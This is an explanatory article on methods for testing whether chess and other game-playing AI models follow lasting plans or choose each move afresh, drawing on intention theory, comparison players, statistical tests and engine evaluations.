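# How to test whether a game-playing model follows a lasting plan or plays move by move

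## What counts as a plan in a game

Computer programs that play chess, Othello or video games choose their moves one at a time, but the moves often seem to serve a single purpose. Sometimes the program has chosen an aim, stored it in some form and used it to guide many moves. But a program that works out each move afresh can produce much the same record of moves, so the record alone rarely shows which kind of program produced it. Researchers have several ways to distinguish the two, from comparing the program with very simple players to reading and altering a neural network's internal state.

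A manoeuvre from the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, shows the difficulty. (Chess notation gives each square a column letter and a row number, counted from White's left-hand corner.) In one much-played line, White's knight goes from b1 to d2 on move 11, to f1 on move 13 and to g3 on move 14. From g3 it can jump to f5, just inside Black's half and close to the black king. On move 12, White puts a bishop on c2, where it guards the pawn on e4 that the knight had been guarding.

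One explanation is that White decided on move 11 to bring the knight to g3, and moved the bishop so that the knight could leave d2 safely. The other is that White chose each move using only the position at the time. On move 11 the knight had not yet moved, and d2 was a natural square for it. On move 12 two black pieces attacked e4, so the pawn there needed another guard. On move 13 the knight was blocking White's other bishop. On move 14 it was doing little on the back row, and it could reach a better square on g3. A network trained on human games may not even need these reasons. Many recorded games contain this manoeuvre, so the network could simply have learned that a knight on f1 in such positions goes to g3.

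The first explanation is that White has a persistent plan, meaning an aim that a player adopts at one move and that shapes later moves until the player achieves it, finds it blocked or finds a better one. The second is that White's play is locally patterned, meaning each move is a learned response to the current position or the last few moves, with no aim carried forward.

### Four separate questions

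Discussions of such sequences often conflate four questions that need separate evidence: whether the moves are non-random, whether they are good, whether the player looks ahead, and whether an aim persists.

Moves can be non-random and still be terrible. Suppose a chess program captures the most valuable piece it can and, when it has nothing to capture, pushes its leftmost pawn. Random play would almost never produce the same games, but any club player would beat the program.

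Good moves do not require look-ahead, the use of information about possible future moves to choose the present one. For chess endings with only a few pieces, programmers have computed the outcome of every position and stored the results in a table. A player can play perfectly by finding the current position in the table and making the best move listed there, without considering any future position. The look-ahead happened earlier, when the programmers built the table. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* argues similarly that the designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had done much of its analytical work beforehand, just as players, coaches and books had done much of Kasparov's. A trained network may likewise store the results of earlier analysis in its weights, so strong play alone does not show that the network looks ahead as it plays.

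A player can also look far ahead without keeping a plan from one move to the next. A chess program might search millions of continuations, make its move and then wipe its memory. At move 20, the best line it finds begins an attack on the king. At move 21, a line on the other side of the board scores slightly higher, and the program switches to it because it kept nothing from the previous search that would commit it to the attack.

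Persistence doesn't guarantee any of the rest either. Beginners often decide at the outset to checkmate on f7 with queen and bishop, and they keep making bad moves in pursuit of that aim long after Black has covered the square.

### How the board can carry a plan

Chess and Othello are games of full information, meaning both players see everything on the board. In chess, a complete description of the position also includes a few facts about the past, such as whether castling is still legal and whether the position has occurred before. A player in such a game can make a coherent series of moves without remembering what it was trying to do, because the results of its earlier moves are on the board.

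The point is easiest to see with a little notation. A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what the player receives into a probability for each move. Let *s* be the current position, *h* everything that happened before it and *m* the next move. A memoryless player, which receives only the current position and keeps nothing from earlier moves, satisfies

P(*m* | *s*, *h*) = P(*m* | *s*).

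Under the equation, the history makes no difference to the move once the position is fixed. Successive moves can still depend on one another, because each move changes the position. For example, moving the knight to f1 makes g3 an attractive next square for it.

Suppose a memoryless policy plays the three knight moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 when the moment for each arrives. It then completes the manoeuvre in about a third (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) of the games that reach those moments. A player choosing at random among 30 legal moves each time would complete it once in 27,000 attempts on average. An investigator who compared the policy's record with random play would find an overwhelming difference but learn nothing about whether an aim persisted.

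A long winning sequence does not show that the player has a plan either. Dennett (2006) mentions a forced win, discovered by a chess program, that runs to more than 200 moves without a capture. It would look extraordinarily patient to a spectator, but a player could make every move by consulting a table that lists one correct move for each position, and would carry nothing from one move to the next. (This ignores the rule that allows a draw claim after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

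Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's reasons for expecting human intentions to be stable. One is a "snowball effect", in which acting on an intention changes the world, often so that continuing makes more sense than it did before. Bratman also points to the effort of reconsidering and to habits that favour leaving settled questions alone. The snowball effect works just as well on a player with no memory, because it acts through changes in the world. Only factors within the agent, such as the other two, can produce carry-over, which is the influence of an earlier aim on a later move beyond what the current position explains. A test for persistent plans therefore has to find carry-over.

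### Commitment, and sensible changes of mind

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes intentions from desires by describing people as "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive. In chess, for example, a knight on f1 can go to g3 or e3, and it attacks f5 from either square. If the two squares are equally good, the position offers no reason to prefer one, but a player that settled on g3 three moves earlier has a reason to choose it. A fixed habit of choosing g3 would produce the same move, so the useful comparison is between cases with the same position but different earlier aims.

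Bratman also uses "plan" in two senses. It can mean an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, or it can mean the state of having a plan. A policy is by definition a function from circumstances to actions, so every game-playing network trivially has a plan in the first sense. It is therefore only worth testing whether a network has a plan in the second sense.

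Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, says that state stores the result of deliberation, and that without such storage nothing would connect a plan with later actions. He adds that people readily describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as wanting to win and placing stones intentionally, although it has no internal structures that correspond to those words. Bridewell assumes these structures are absent, which would need to be investigated for any particular trained network, but he is right that people's readiness to describe a program this way is not evidence that it has them.

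A player can also make a move for a purpose without being committed to a plan. Bratman gives the example of a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Because each target is hard to hit, it is reasonable for him to try for both. But intentions, unlike desires, should be achievable together, so he cannot reasonably intend to hit target one and also intend to hit target two. Similarly, a chess player can make a move that would support an attack on either wing without having committed to either attack.

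*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment precisely by stating when an agent may drop a goal. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives a shorter version of the definition, in which a committed agent believes that its goal is not yet true and wants it to become true. The agent keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal has come true, that it never will, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

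How readily an agent lets go can vary. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (the letters stand for belief, desire and intention), define three strategies, which the knight's journey to f5 can illustrate:

- **Blind commitment.** The agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. If Black moves a pawn to g6, where it attacks f5, a blindly committed player still heads for f5 and may simply lose the knight.
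- **Single-minded commitment.** The agent keeps its intention for as long as it believes success is possible. It gives up on f5 once it concludes that the knight can never settle there.
- **Open-minded commitment.** The agent keeps its intention for as long as the intention is still one of its goals. It may abandon a perfectly available f5 because Black has left a rook undefended elsewhere.

Rao and Georgeff also allow mixtures, such as an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A test that took every abandoned aim as evidence of no plan would detect only blind commitment, the least sensible kind for chess.

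It is just as easy to make the opposite error and excuse every change of course as a better plan. An investigator who does this will never find a player without plans. Suppose a player ranks all possible aims from scratch at every move and follows the top one. It fits the wording of open-minded commitment, because it keeps each aim for exactly as long as that aim is its goal. But its moves depend only on the current position, so it is still a memoryless player, and ranking aims is just an extra step in its calculations. To count as a plan, an aim must resist change at least enough to survive when a rival is equally good.

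Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, treats resistance to reconsidering a plan as rational for agents with substantial resource limits. A fast chess program may have time to reconsider fully at every move, in which case it gains little from keeping an old aim. Finding no persistent plan in a player therefore doesn't mean that it plays badly.

Evidence of a plan also depends on timing. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that abandons each errand as soon as someone gives it another. After a software update, it keeps every errand but delays each one until the last moment, so most of them finish late or not at all. Similarly, a knight that reaches f5 forty moves after the model supposedly decided to put it there is poor evidence of a plan. Before looking at the games, an investigator should set the period within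 which an aim must show in the model's moves.

### The players and the basic terms

The conclusions we can draw from a test depend on what the player receives at each move and where it could store an aim. A network might store an aim in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

| Player | What it receives at each move | Where an aim could last between moves |
|---|---|---|
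| Network that receives one position | The current position | Only on the board |
| Language model that reads the game record | The moves so far, as text | The record, and the model's activations at earlier moves |
| Recurrent agent | The current view of the game and a hidden state, a set of numbers that the agent updates at every step | The hidden state |
| Engine with explicit search | The current position, from which it generates and scores future ones | Results of earlier searches, if the engine keeps them |
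| Language model that reasons in writing | The position or record, with any earlier reasoning still in its input | The written reasoning, as well as the places open to other language models |

Some systems don't fit neatly into one category. The network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, receives several preceding positions as well as the current one, so it is not strictly memoryless. If an operator deletes a language model's reasoning after every move, the model loses the most obvious place to keep a written plan.

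A model can use memory without having a plan. A language model that receives only a list of moves needs the earlier ones to work out where the pieces stand. In Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, each team can't see much of the map, so a recurrent agent needs its hidden state to keep track of opponents who have gone out of view. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the whole board is visible, but an agent's hidden state might still hold unfinished calculations without any settled aim. This is one reason researchers use a separate three-part definition of planning for Sokoban agents.

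A half-move is one move by one side, so White's fourteenth move is the game's twenty-seventh half-move. Some papers call a half-move a "move", which can make a player seem to look twice as far ahead as it does. An Elo rating is a measure of playing strength based on results against other rated players, and a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76 percent. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a position, according to an engine or a puzzle's author.

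The remaining two terms concern the inside of a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to those activations, made to test whether the network's moves change as predicted. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses to choose a move, so researchers follow a successful probe with an intervention.

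## Setting up the test with rival explanations and comparison players

Only the board, the game record, a hidden state or the model's own notes can carry a plan from one move to the next. Reading the code that runs the games is the surest way to find out which of these channels a model has. The code shows, for example, whether the operator starts a fresh conversation for every move or lets an engine keep the results of its last search.

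The model can always see the board, but the investigator can usually block the other channels that carry information between moves, one at a time. They can give a language model a description of the current position instead of the list of moves, reset a hidden state before each move, or delete the model's notes. These changes can have side effects. For example, resetting a Dota 2 agent's hidden state also erases its record of opponents it can't currently see, so if it then played worse, that would not show that it had lost a plan.

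If the model receives only the current board at each move, it has no memory and cannot carry a plan from one move to the next. The investigator can still test whether it looks ahead, as researchers have done with chess networks that receive a single position.

When a model does have memory, it may be using it only to keep track of the game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, reduced this problem by choosing a task in which the agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, could see the whole grid at every step as it moved toward a goal square. An agent in this setup may still have other ways to carry information from one move to the next, but it doesn't need them to keep track of hidden parts of the game.

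### Six comparison players

The next step is to build players whose methods are known and run them on the same positions as the model. If a player without a plan does as well as the model on a test, the model's result is not evidence that it has one.

The simplest of these players picks legal moves at random. An n-gram model counts how often each move follows each short sequence of moves in a collection of games, and predicts the next move from those counts. A one-move greedy player tries each legal move, scores the resulting position by a simple rule such as the value of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. A memoryless imitator is a network trained to predict human moves from the current position alone. A memoryless player with search works through future moves as an engine does, chooses a move, and then deletes its calculations.

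The investigator gives the remaining player a plan, such as bringing a knight to f5 within ten moves unless Black covers the square. If a test cannot distinguish this player from the memoryless ones, a negative result from that test is not evidence that the real model lacks a plan.

| Comparison player | Engine evaluation of its moves | Equivalent positions | Same position, different history | Future moves readable inside the player |
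|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | Very poor | No preference in any of them | No change | None |
| N-gram model | Reasonable in common openings, poor later | Different moves if the position arises by another move order | Change if the last few half-moves differ | Only common continuations |
| One-move greedy player | Wins material, misses replies | Same choice, apart from ties | No change | None |
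| Memoryless imitator | Close to the players it copies | Mostly the same choice, less reliably in unfamiliar positions | No change | Possibly, where the position makes them predictable |
| Memoryless player with search | Strong | Mostly the same choice | No change | Yes, but it works them out afresh at each move |
| Player with an explicit plan | Depends on the plan | Same aim, adapted to the position | Moves follow the aim it received | Yes, and the aim lasts over several moves |

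An n-gram model responds to history without an aim. A test that swaps histories therefore has to use histories that differ only in moves earlier than those the n-gram model uses. Stated plans need a baseline too. Anyone could write a plausible plan to go with a memoryless player's moves, and some of those plans would come true because the moves were likely anyway.

Leaving out comparison players between random play and deep search can produce the wrong answer, as a study of human players shows. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge the likely outcomes of 121 board games, almost all of them unfamiliar, before playing them. The researchers tried to reproduce these judgements with simulated players. Random play accounted for 47 percent of the variation between games, and a player that searched to a depth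 of about five accounted for 65 percent. With only those two, deep search would have looked like the better explanation. But a player that looked one move ahead accounted for 81 percent, about as much as the noise in people's answers allowed. The study tested judgements about whole games, not choices of move, but the same mistake is possible when testing a chess model.

A fair test of a chess model needs positions in which the comparison players would choose different moves. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead, according to how probable each made people's choices. The best-fitting planner was usually the shallowest one that could solve the problem. People who can plan eight steps ahead will therefore look like shallow planners if they only get easy problems.

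### What an n-gram model can do without a plan

In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) built n-gram players from games on Lichess, a free chess site. They sorted the games into seven groups by player rating and trained one model on each group, using roughly 500,000 to 3 million games per model. Each model predicts the next move from at most four previous half-moves, treated as plain text. It isn't given the board position or the rules, so it can propose illegal moves.

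These models still captured much about how people play. The researchers guessed which group a game came from by picking the model that gave the game's moves the highest total probability. They were right for 31.7 percent of games using the first 16 half-moves and 26.8 percent using the first 100. Random guessing among seven equal groups would be right 14.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell most for the highest-rated group, from 43.3 to 15.3 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

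Zhong and colleagues also used the chosen model to predict moves. Their benchmark took the most confident prediction from any of the seven models. Choosing a model by skill group improved accuracy over that benchmark by up to 6.6 percent, and by up to 39.1 percent when the real move only had to be among the model's top three. The share of moves predicted correctly was still fairly low overall, and lowest around the fiftieth half-move.

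An n-gram model that uses only the last four half-moves can still continue the knight manoeuvre in the Ruy Lopez. Just before White plays the knight to g3, those half-moves include the bishop's move to c2 and the knight's move to f1. The model can learn that the knight often goes to g3 next, even though the knight's first step, to d2, is too far back for it to use. A series of such predictions could reproduce the whole manoeuvre. Memorised sequences are most useful for predicting moves in the opening, so an investigator looking for plans should give more weight to later play.

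### Tests of non-randomness

The simplest test of whether a sequence has structure is to shuffle it. The investigator computes a measure of order in a game, such as how often a player moves the same piece twice in a row, then computes it again for many random reorderings of the same moves. If the real game scores higher than nearly all the reorderings, the order matters. But even a player that chooses legal moves at random can pass this test, because a knight has to reach f1 before it can leave f1. It is better to compare the real game with games of random legal moves, which obey the same rules.

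How unlikely a pattern looks depends on what it is compared with. Bobby Fischer claimed that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged every game of their 1985 world championship match. His only concrete evidence was that White made 18 consecutive moves to light squares in the fourth game. In *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, Segal (2007) first treated each move as a coin toss between light and dark squares, and estimated that a run this long would appear in about 9 of every 100,000 games of the same length. But when the run began, 33 of White's 43 legal moves went to light squares. When Segal accounted for the legal moves at each turn, the estimate rose to about 650 in every 100,000, roughly seventy times higher.

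Another approach uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next move remains when the previous *k* moves are known:

H(*k*) = −Σ P(*c*, *m*) log₂ P(*m* | *c*).

The sum runs over every sequence *c* of *k* moves and every possible next move *m*. The entropy is 3 bits if eight moves are always equally likely and 0 if the next move is certain. If it falls as *k* increases, earlier moves help predict later ones. If it stops falling at some value of *k*, the sequence has Markov order *k*, so moves further back add nothing to the prediction.

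Simple counting is unreliable for long sequences because they rarely recur. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), researchers ran 100,000 games between chess engines and measured the entropy of the sequences from move 15 to move 20. They found 16.58 bits, and the largest value possible with 100,000 games is 16.61, so almost every game had its own sequence. An investigator who counted what followed such a sequence would usually find one continuation and wrongly conclude that the player was almost perfectly predictable. Fitting the predictive model on some games and measuring its predictions on others avoids this error.

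Even real long-range dependence is weak evidence of a plan, because the board position alone can produce it. If White moves the king on move 8, White cannot castle on move 20, so there is a dependence across twelve moves even if the player remembers nothing. Tests of conditional entropy and Markov order can therefore rule out random legal play, but every other comparison player in the table can pass them. Failing these tests isn't conclusive either, since a single game of 63 moves gives little chance of detecting dependence between moves, as Segal notes.

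### Scoring a plan against a local explanation

A more informative test pits the best local explanation against a plan and asks which predicted the moves better. Let P_plan be the probability that the plan model gives to the move actually played, and P_local the probability from the local model. The evidence from a series of moves is the sum of the log ratios:

ln *R* = Σ ln (P_plan / P_local).

Suppose that over ten moves the plan model gives the actual moves a mean probability of 0.36 and the local model gives them 0.30. (These numbers are invented, and the means are geometric because the probabilities multiply.) The log ratio is 10 × ln(0.36 / 0.30) = 1.82, so the moves are about six times as probable under the plan model. An investigator who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at about 6 to 1 in favour of the plan.

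The test is only as reliable as the local model. If that model undervalues knights on f5, a plan to reach f5 will seem to explain moves that are simply good. The investigator should use the strongest local model available, such as a large memoryless imitator. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* takes a similar approach, comparing a search-based model of human play with a neural network's predictions and using the comparison to improve the search-based model.

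Players that search are harder to include because the calculation needs a probability for each move, and a search normally returns only one move. Running the search many times with some randomness gives an estimate of these probabilities but takes a lot of computation. *Schema-based predictive eye movements support sequential memory encoding* avoided that computation by replacing a search model with a one-move player that scored features such as how many pieces a move would put in a row.

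MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the same idea into a general measure. They call a system directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does. Given a goal, they consider players at every level of competence, with move probabilities

P(*m* | *s*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*m*, *s*)).

Here *Q* is the move's expected value for the goal, and β sets how strongly the player favours better moves. They find the β that best predicts the actual choices. They then take the average log probability of those choices and subtract the log probability under uniform random choice.

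Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and random choice has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

The baseline is random choice, so a positive score rules out only the simplest comparison player. A greedy chess player that takes every piece it can would also score well for the goal of winning material. A test for plans has to subtract the best local player's log probability instead of the random player's.

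The choice of goal also matters, because achieving a goal is weak evidence that the player was aiming for it if many ways of playing achieve it. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier by enlarging the area that counted as success, and the optimal player's score fell. For a chess model, "put the knight on f5 by move 20" is a much more useful candidate than "improve the knight".

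A goal can also be permanent, so the player doesn't need to carry it from one move to the next. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without search. They regard it as entirely reactive, although "it wants to win" describes it far more simply than a list of its weights. To find a persistent plan, the investigator has to look at aims that vary between games. One model should adopt an aim and keep it, while its rival should choose again from the same aims at every move.

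Orseau and colleagues built much of what this comparison needs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. One explanation is that the triangle is heading for a balloon, and the other is that it is a "device" that reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last action. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the log odds favoured the device explanation by about 19. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the goal explanation by 6.85, or more than 900 to 1.

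In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. On a scale where lower is better, a model with one fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5. A model whose goal could occasionally change scored 30.3. A plan model for chess also needs to allow for changes of goal.

### The cost of choosing a plan afterwards

The odds of 6 to 1 in the invented example assume that the investigator named the plan before seeing the moves. An investigator who instead tries eight plans after seeing the game and reports the one that fits best is more likely to find a plan that fits by luck.

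The correction follows from Orseau and colleagues' method for unknown goals, which gives each of *N* goals a prior weight of 1/*N* and averages the probabilities. A plan that was one of eight candidates therefore starts with an eighth of the weight, which subtracts ln 8 = 2.08 from its log ratio. This leaves 1.82 − 2.08 = −0.26, or odds of about 0.8 to 1, so the evidence no longer favors a plan.

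The full correction of ln 8 is an upper limit, because the other seven plans may also explain some of the moves. If each of them did as well as the local model, the average odds would be about 1.6 to 1, which is still very weak evidence. At the same rate of 0.18 per move, it would take 22 moves instead of ten to return to odds of 6 to 1 after the full correction.

There are often more candidates than there appear to be. Segal points out that Fischer would presumably have been just as struck by a run of moves to dark squares, and Fischer had 144 games between the two champions in which to find one. Segal also searched Fischer's own games and found one from 1957 in which Fischer made 13 consecutive moves to dark squares. By the same method, that run was even less probable than the one Fischer complained about.

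Some goals fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic player is perfectly directed towards the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. They avoid this problem by defining goals over outcomes rather than moves, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. Before seeing a chess model's games, the investigator can write down the candidate plans, the number of moves allowed for each, and what would count as blocking it. Investigators who don't know what to look for can search half of the games for plans and test any they find on the other half.

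### Counting games instead of moves

Ten moves from one game are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If a game happens to suit the plan model, most of its log ratios will be high together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a correction for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. For chess, each game is a group. Let *s*_ig be the log ratio for move *i* of game *g*, *s̄* the average over all *n* moves, and SE the ordinary standard error. The corrected error is

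SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_g Σ_i Σ_j≠i (*s*_ig − *s̄*)(*s*_jg − *s̄*)].

The extra term grows when moves from the same game tend to fall on the same side of the average. On one reading test, Miller found the corrected error was three times the ordinary one.

Even a modest correlation between moves in the same game can greatly increase the standard error. If an investigator has 40 games with 25 scored moves each, and the log ratios of any two moves in the same game have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 1.84 times as large as it would be for independent moves. The 1,000 moves then give an estimate only as precise as one from about 294 independent moves.

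Forty games may also be too few for the formula. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, even when corrected for groups. The paper recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly.

Separate games can be related too. *Memory and long-range correlations in chess games* (2013) reports correlations between successive games in a database. With a trained model, a more obvious worry is that many games begin the same way. Two games that are identical up to move 12 provide only one test of a plan the model supposedly adopted on move 11. It helps to start games from varied positions and to treat all games that share an opening as one group.

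### Whether a goal is only in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits the system it represents. One of their arguments is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after cheese in general, that particular piece, or relief from hunger. Likewise, a chess model that puts a knight on f5 might have been aiming for f5, for the black king, or for any good square in Black's half.

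They also object that MacDermott and colleagues' framework treats everything around a single decision-maker as chance. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a difficulty for chess, where a player may move a knight away from f5 to mislead the opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system is enough either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used classifiers to try to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for it to have a recognisable form. That result has limited bearing on probes of game-playing models, because these probes read the activations of a single network and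 don't compare the weights of many separately trained ones.

The objection is strong against a goal-directedness score used on its own but weaker against a comparison between rival explanations, because one explanation can predict new moves better than another even if people invented both. For example, once Black covers f5, an aim of reaching f5 predicts different moves from an aim of attacking the king. If two descriptions of an aim always predict the same moves, the investigator can leave the choice between them open.

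In one grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. It may have fetched the key in order to open the door, or it may simply have tended to walk towards keys. These explanations predict different behaviour when there is no door. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken steps went towards the key. Attraction to keys therefore explained at least some of its behaviour, and the researchers could establish this without first defining what a goal is.

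Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. The claim that a model has a persistent plan is also narrower than the claim that it has goals. It implies that a different earlier aim would have led to a different move in the same position, and an experimenter can check this by changing the aim. If the only evidence for a plan is that it predicts the model's moves better than the move-by-move players built so far, a better move-by-move player could still overturn the result.

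## What engine evaluation can and cannot show

Chess engines are much stronger than any move-by-move player an investigator could build by hand, so they are a natural choice for scoring a model's moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, two of the leading engines. An engine like Stockfish can measure the quality of a model's moves in fine detail, but it can't show whether the model chose them to serve a lasting aim. It can still help an investigator find the positions where such an aim would make a difference.

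### The usual measures

Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the score of the best available move minus the score of the move played. Researchers usually average this loss over a game.

A pawn matters more in an equal game than in one that is nearly won, so researchers often convert centipawns into a winning chance with a formula from Lichess:

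win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

| Engine score (centipawns) | Winning chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| +100 | 59.1% |
| +300 | 75.1% |
| +1000 | 97.5% |
| +1500 | 99.6% |

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale to sort bad moves into Lichess's three categories. A move is an inaccuracy if it lowers the player's winning chance by at least 10 points, a mistake at 20 and a blunder at 30. From an equal position, a blunder means losing about 377 centipawns. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, it means losing about 800, and that player can lose more than 400 centipawns without committing even an inaccuracy.

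Two other measures compare the player's choices with the engine's. Best-move agreement is the share of positions in which both choose the same move. Kendall's tau compares their rankings of all the legal moves. It is the number of pairs of moves that the player and engine rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four legal moves make six pairs, so if the player and engine differ on one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

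The remaining measures cover more than one move. Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the player finds every move of the solution. Elo depends only on the results of whole games.

### Why these measures cannot detect a plan

Let *Q*(*s*, *m*) be the engine's score for move *m* in position *s*. The loss is

*L*(*s*, *m*) = max *Q*(*s*, ·) − *Q*(*s*, *m*),

where the first term is the score of the best legal move. Nothing in this formula refers to the history *h*. A memoryless player that always chooses a top-scoring move therefore has an average loss of zero, which is the best possible result. If several moves tie for the top score, it makes no difference whether the player picks among them by tossing a coin, by habit or because of a plan it adopted ten moves earlier. The same argument covers best-move agreement and Kendall's tau, since both look at one position at a time.

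Elo might seem more promising because it reflects whole games. But any player with a memory has a memoryless double that gets the same results. To build it, average the original player's choices over all the histories that bring it to a position:

P_double(*m* | *s*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *s*) P(*m* | *s*, *h*).

Suppose both players face an opponent that also responds only to the position. The two players start from the same position and are equally likely to play any given first move, so they are equally likely to reach any given second position, and so on through the game. They therefore have the same expected loss, win rate and Elo. This requires *s* to be the complete position, including the move number and any repetitions. An opponent with memory could make their Elo ratings differ by learning to anticipate the original player's plans, but the difference would also depend on how well the opponent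 learned.

The invented games below show how little one can learn from the average loss. White can attack on the kingside or advance on the queenside, and the engine rates the two options about equally throughout.

| White's move | Player A's choice | Loss | Player B's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | King's side | 0 | King's side | 0 |
| 2 | King's side | 10 | Queen's side | 0 |
| 3 | King's side | 0 | Queen's side | 20 |
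| 4 | King's side | 0 | King's side | 0 |
| 5 | King's side | 20 | Queen's side | 10 |
| 6 | King's side | 0 | King's side | 0 |
| 7 | King's side | 10 | King's side | 0 |
| 8 | King's side | 0 | Queen's side | 10 |

Both players lose an average of 5 centipawns per move, and both find a best move five times out of eight. Player A never changes wings, while Player B changes five times. (Player A may still have no plan. A memoryless player with a general taste for attacking kings would produce the same record.)

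An engine scores a change of plan as a loss only when the wasted time matters. If White's attack has to arrive before Black's, for example, switching wings is a bad move. But continuing the attack is then the best move, so a strong memoryless player will find it too.

### A very strong player with no memory

This matters because memoryless players can be strong. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained one that plays at grandmaster level against people online. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then removed duplicate positions and shuffled the rest, so the positions were not in game order during training.

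They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the winning chance that Stockfish assigns to a given move in a given position. The network receives the current position as text, without the earlier moves. The program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, so it is a greedy one-move player with a very good scoring rule.

| Player | Explicit search | Puzzles solved | Lichess blitz Elo against bots | Against humans |
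|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 95.4% | 2299 | 2895 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 66.5% | 1755 | not tested |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 99.6% | 2620 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 99.8% | 2713 | not tested |

The puzzle result is the most useful one here, because a puzzle requires a whole sequence of correct moves and so looks like a test of planning. The network solved nearly as many of the 10,000 puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, and only 1.33 percent of their starting positions were in its training data. It could not have carried a plan from one puzzle move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues attribute its success to scores good enough that it can simply take the best-looking move each time. (Whether such networks look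 ahead internally while scoring a move is a separate question, which researchers have studied with puzzles of a similar kind.)

A model can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A 9-million-parameter version agreed with Stockfish's best move in 63.0 percent of test positions and solved 83.3 percent of a smaller set of puzzles, but its Kendall's tau was only 0.259. Kendall's tau covers every pair of legal moves, so a position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs to rank, and most of them involve moves no sensible player would consider. Another version, trained only to imitate Stockfish's best move, scored about 6 points lower on best-move agreement and about 18 points lower on puzzles, where one wrong move fails the whole puzzle.

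Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master level to review the 270-million-parameter network's games, and the reviewers wrote that it often gives up material "for long-term strategic gain". But in one game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and scored Black as better, while Stockfish scored White as better. On the next move, the network's evaluation reversed to match Stockfish's. A sacrifice can lead to an advantage twenty moves later even if the player that made it kept no record of why.

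### Failing to finish won games

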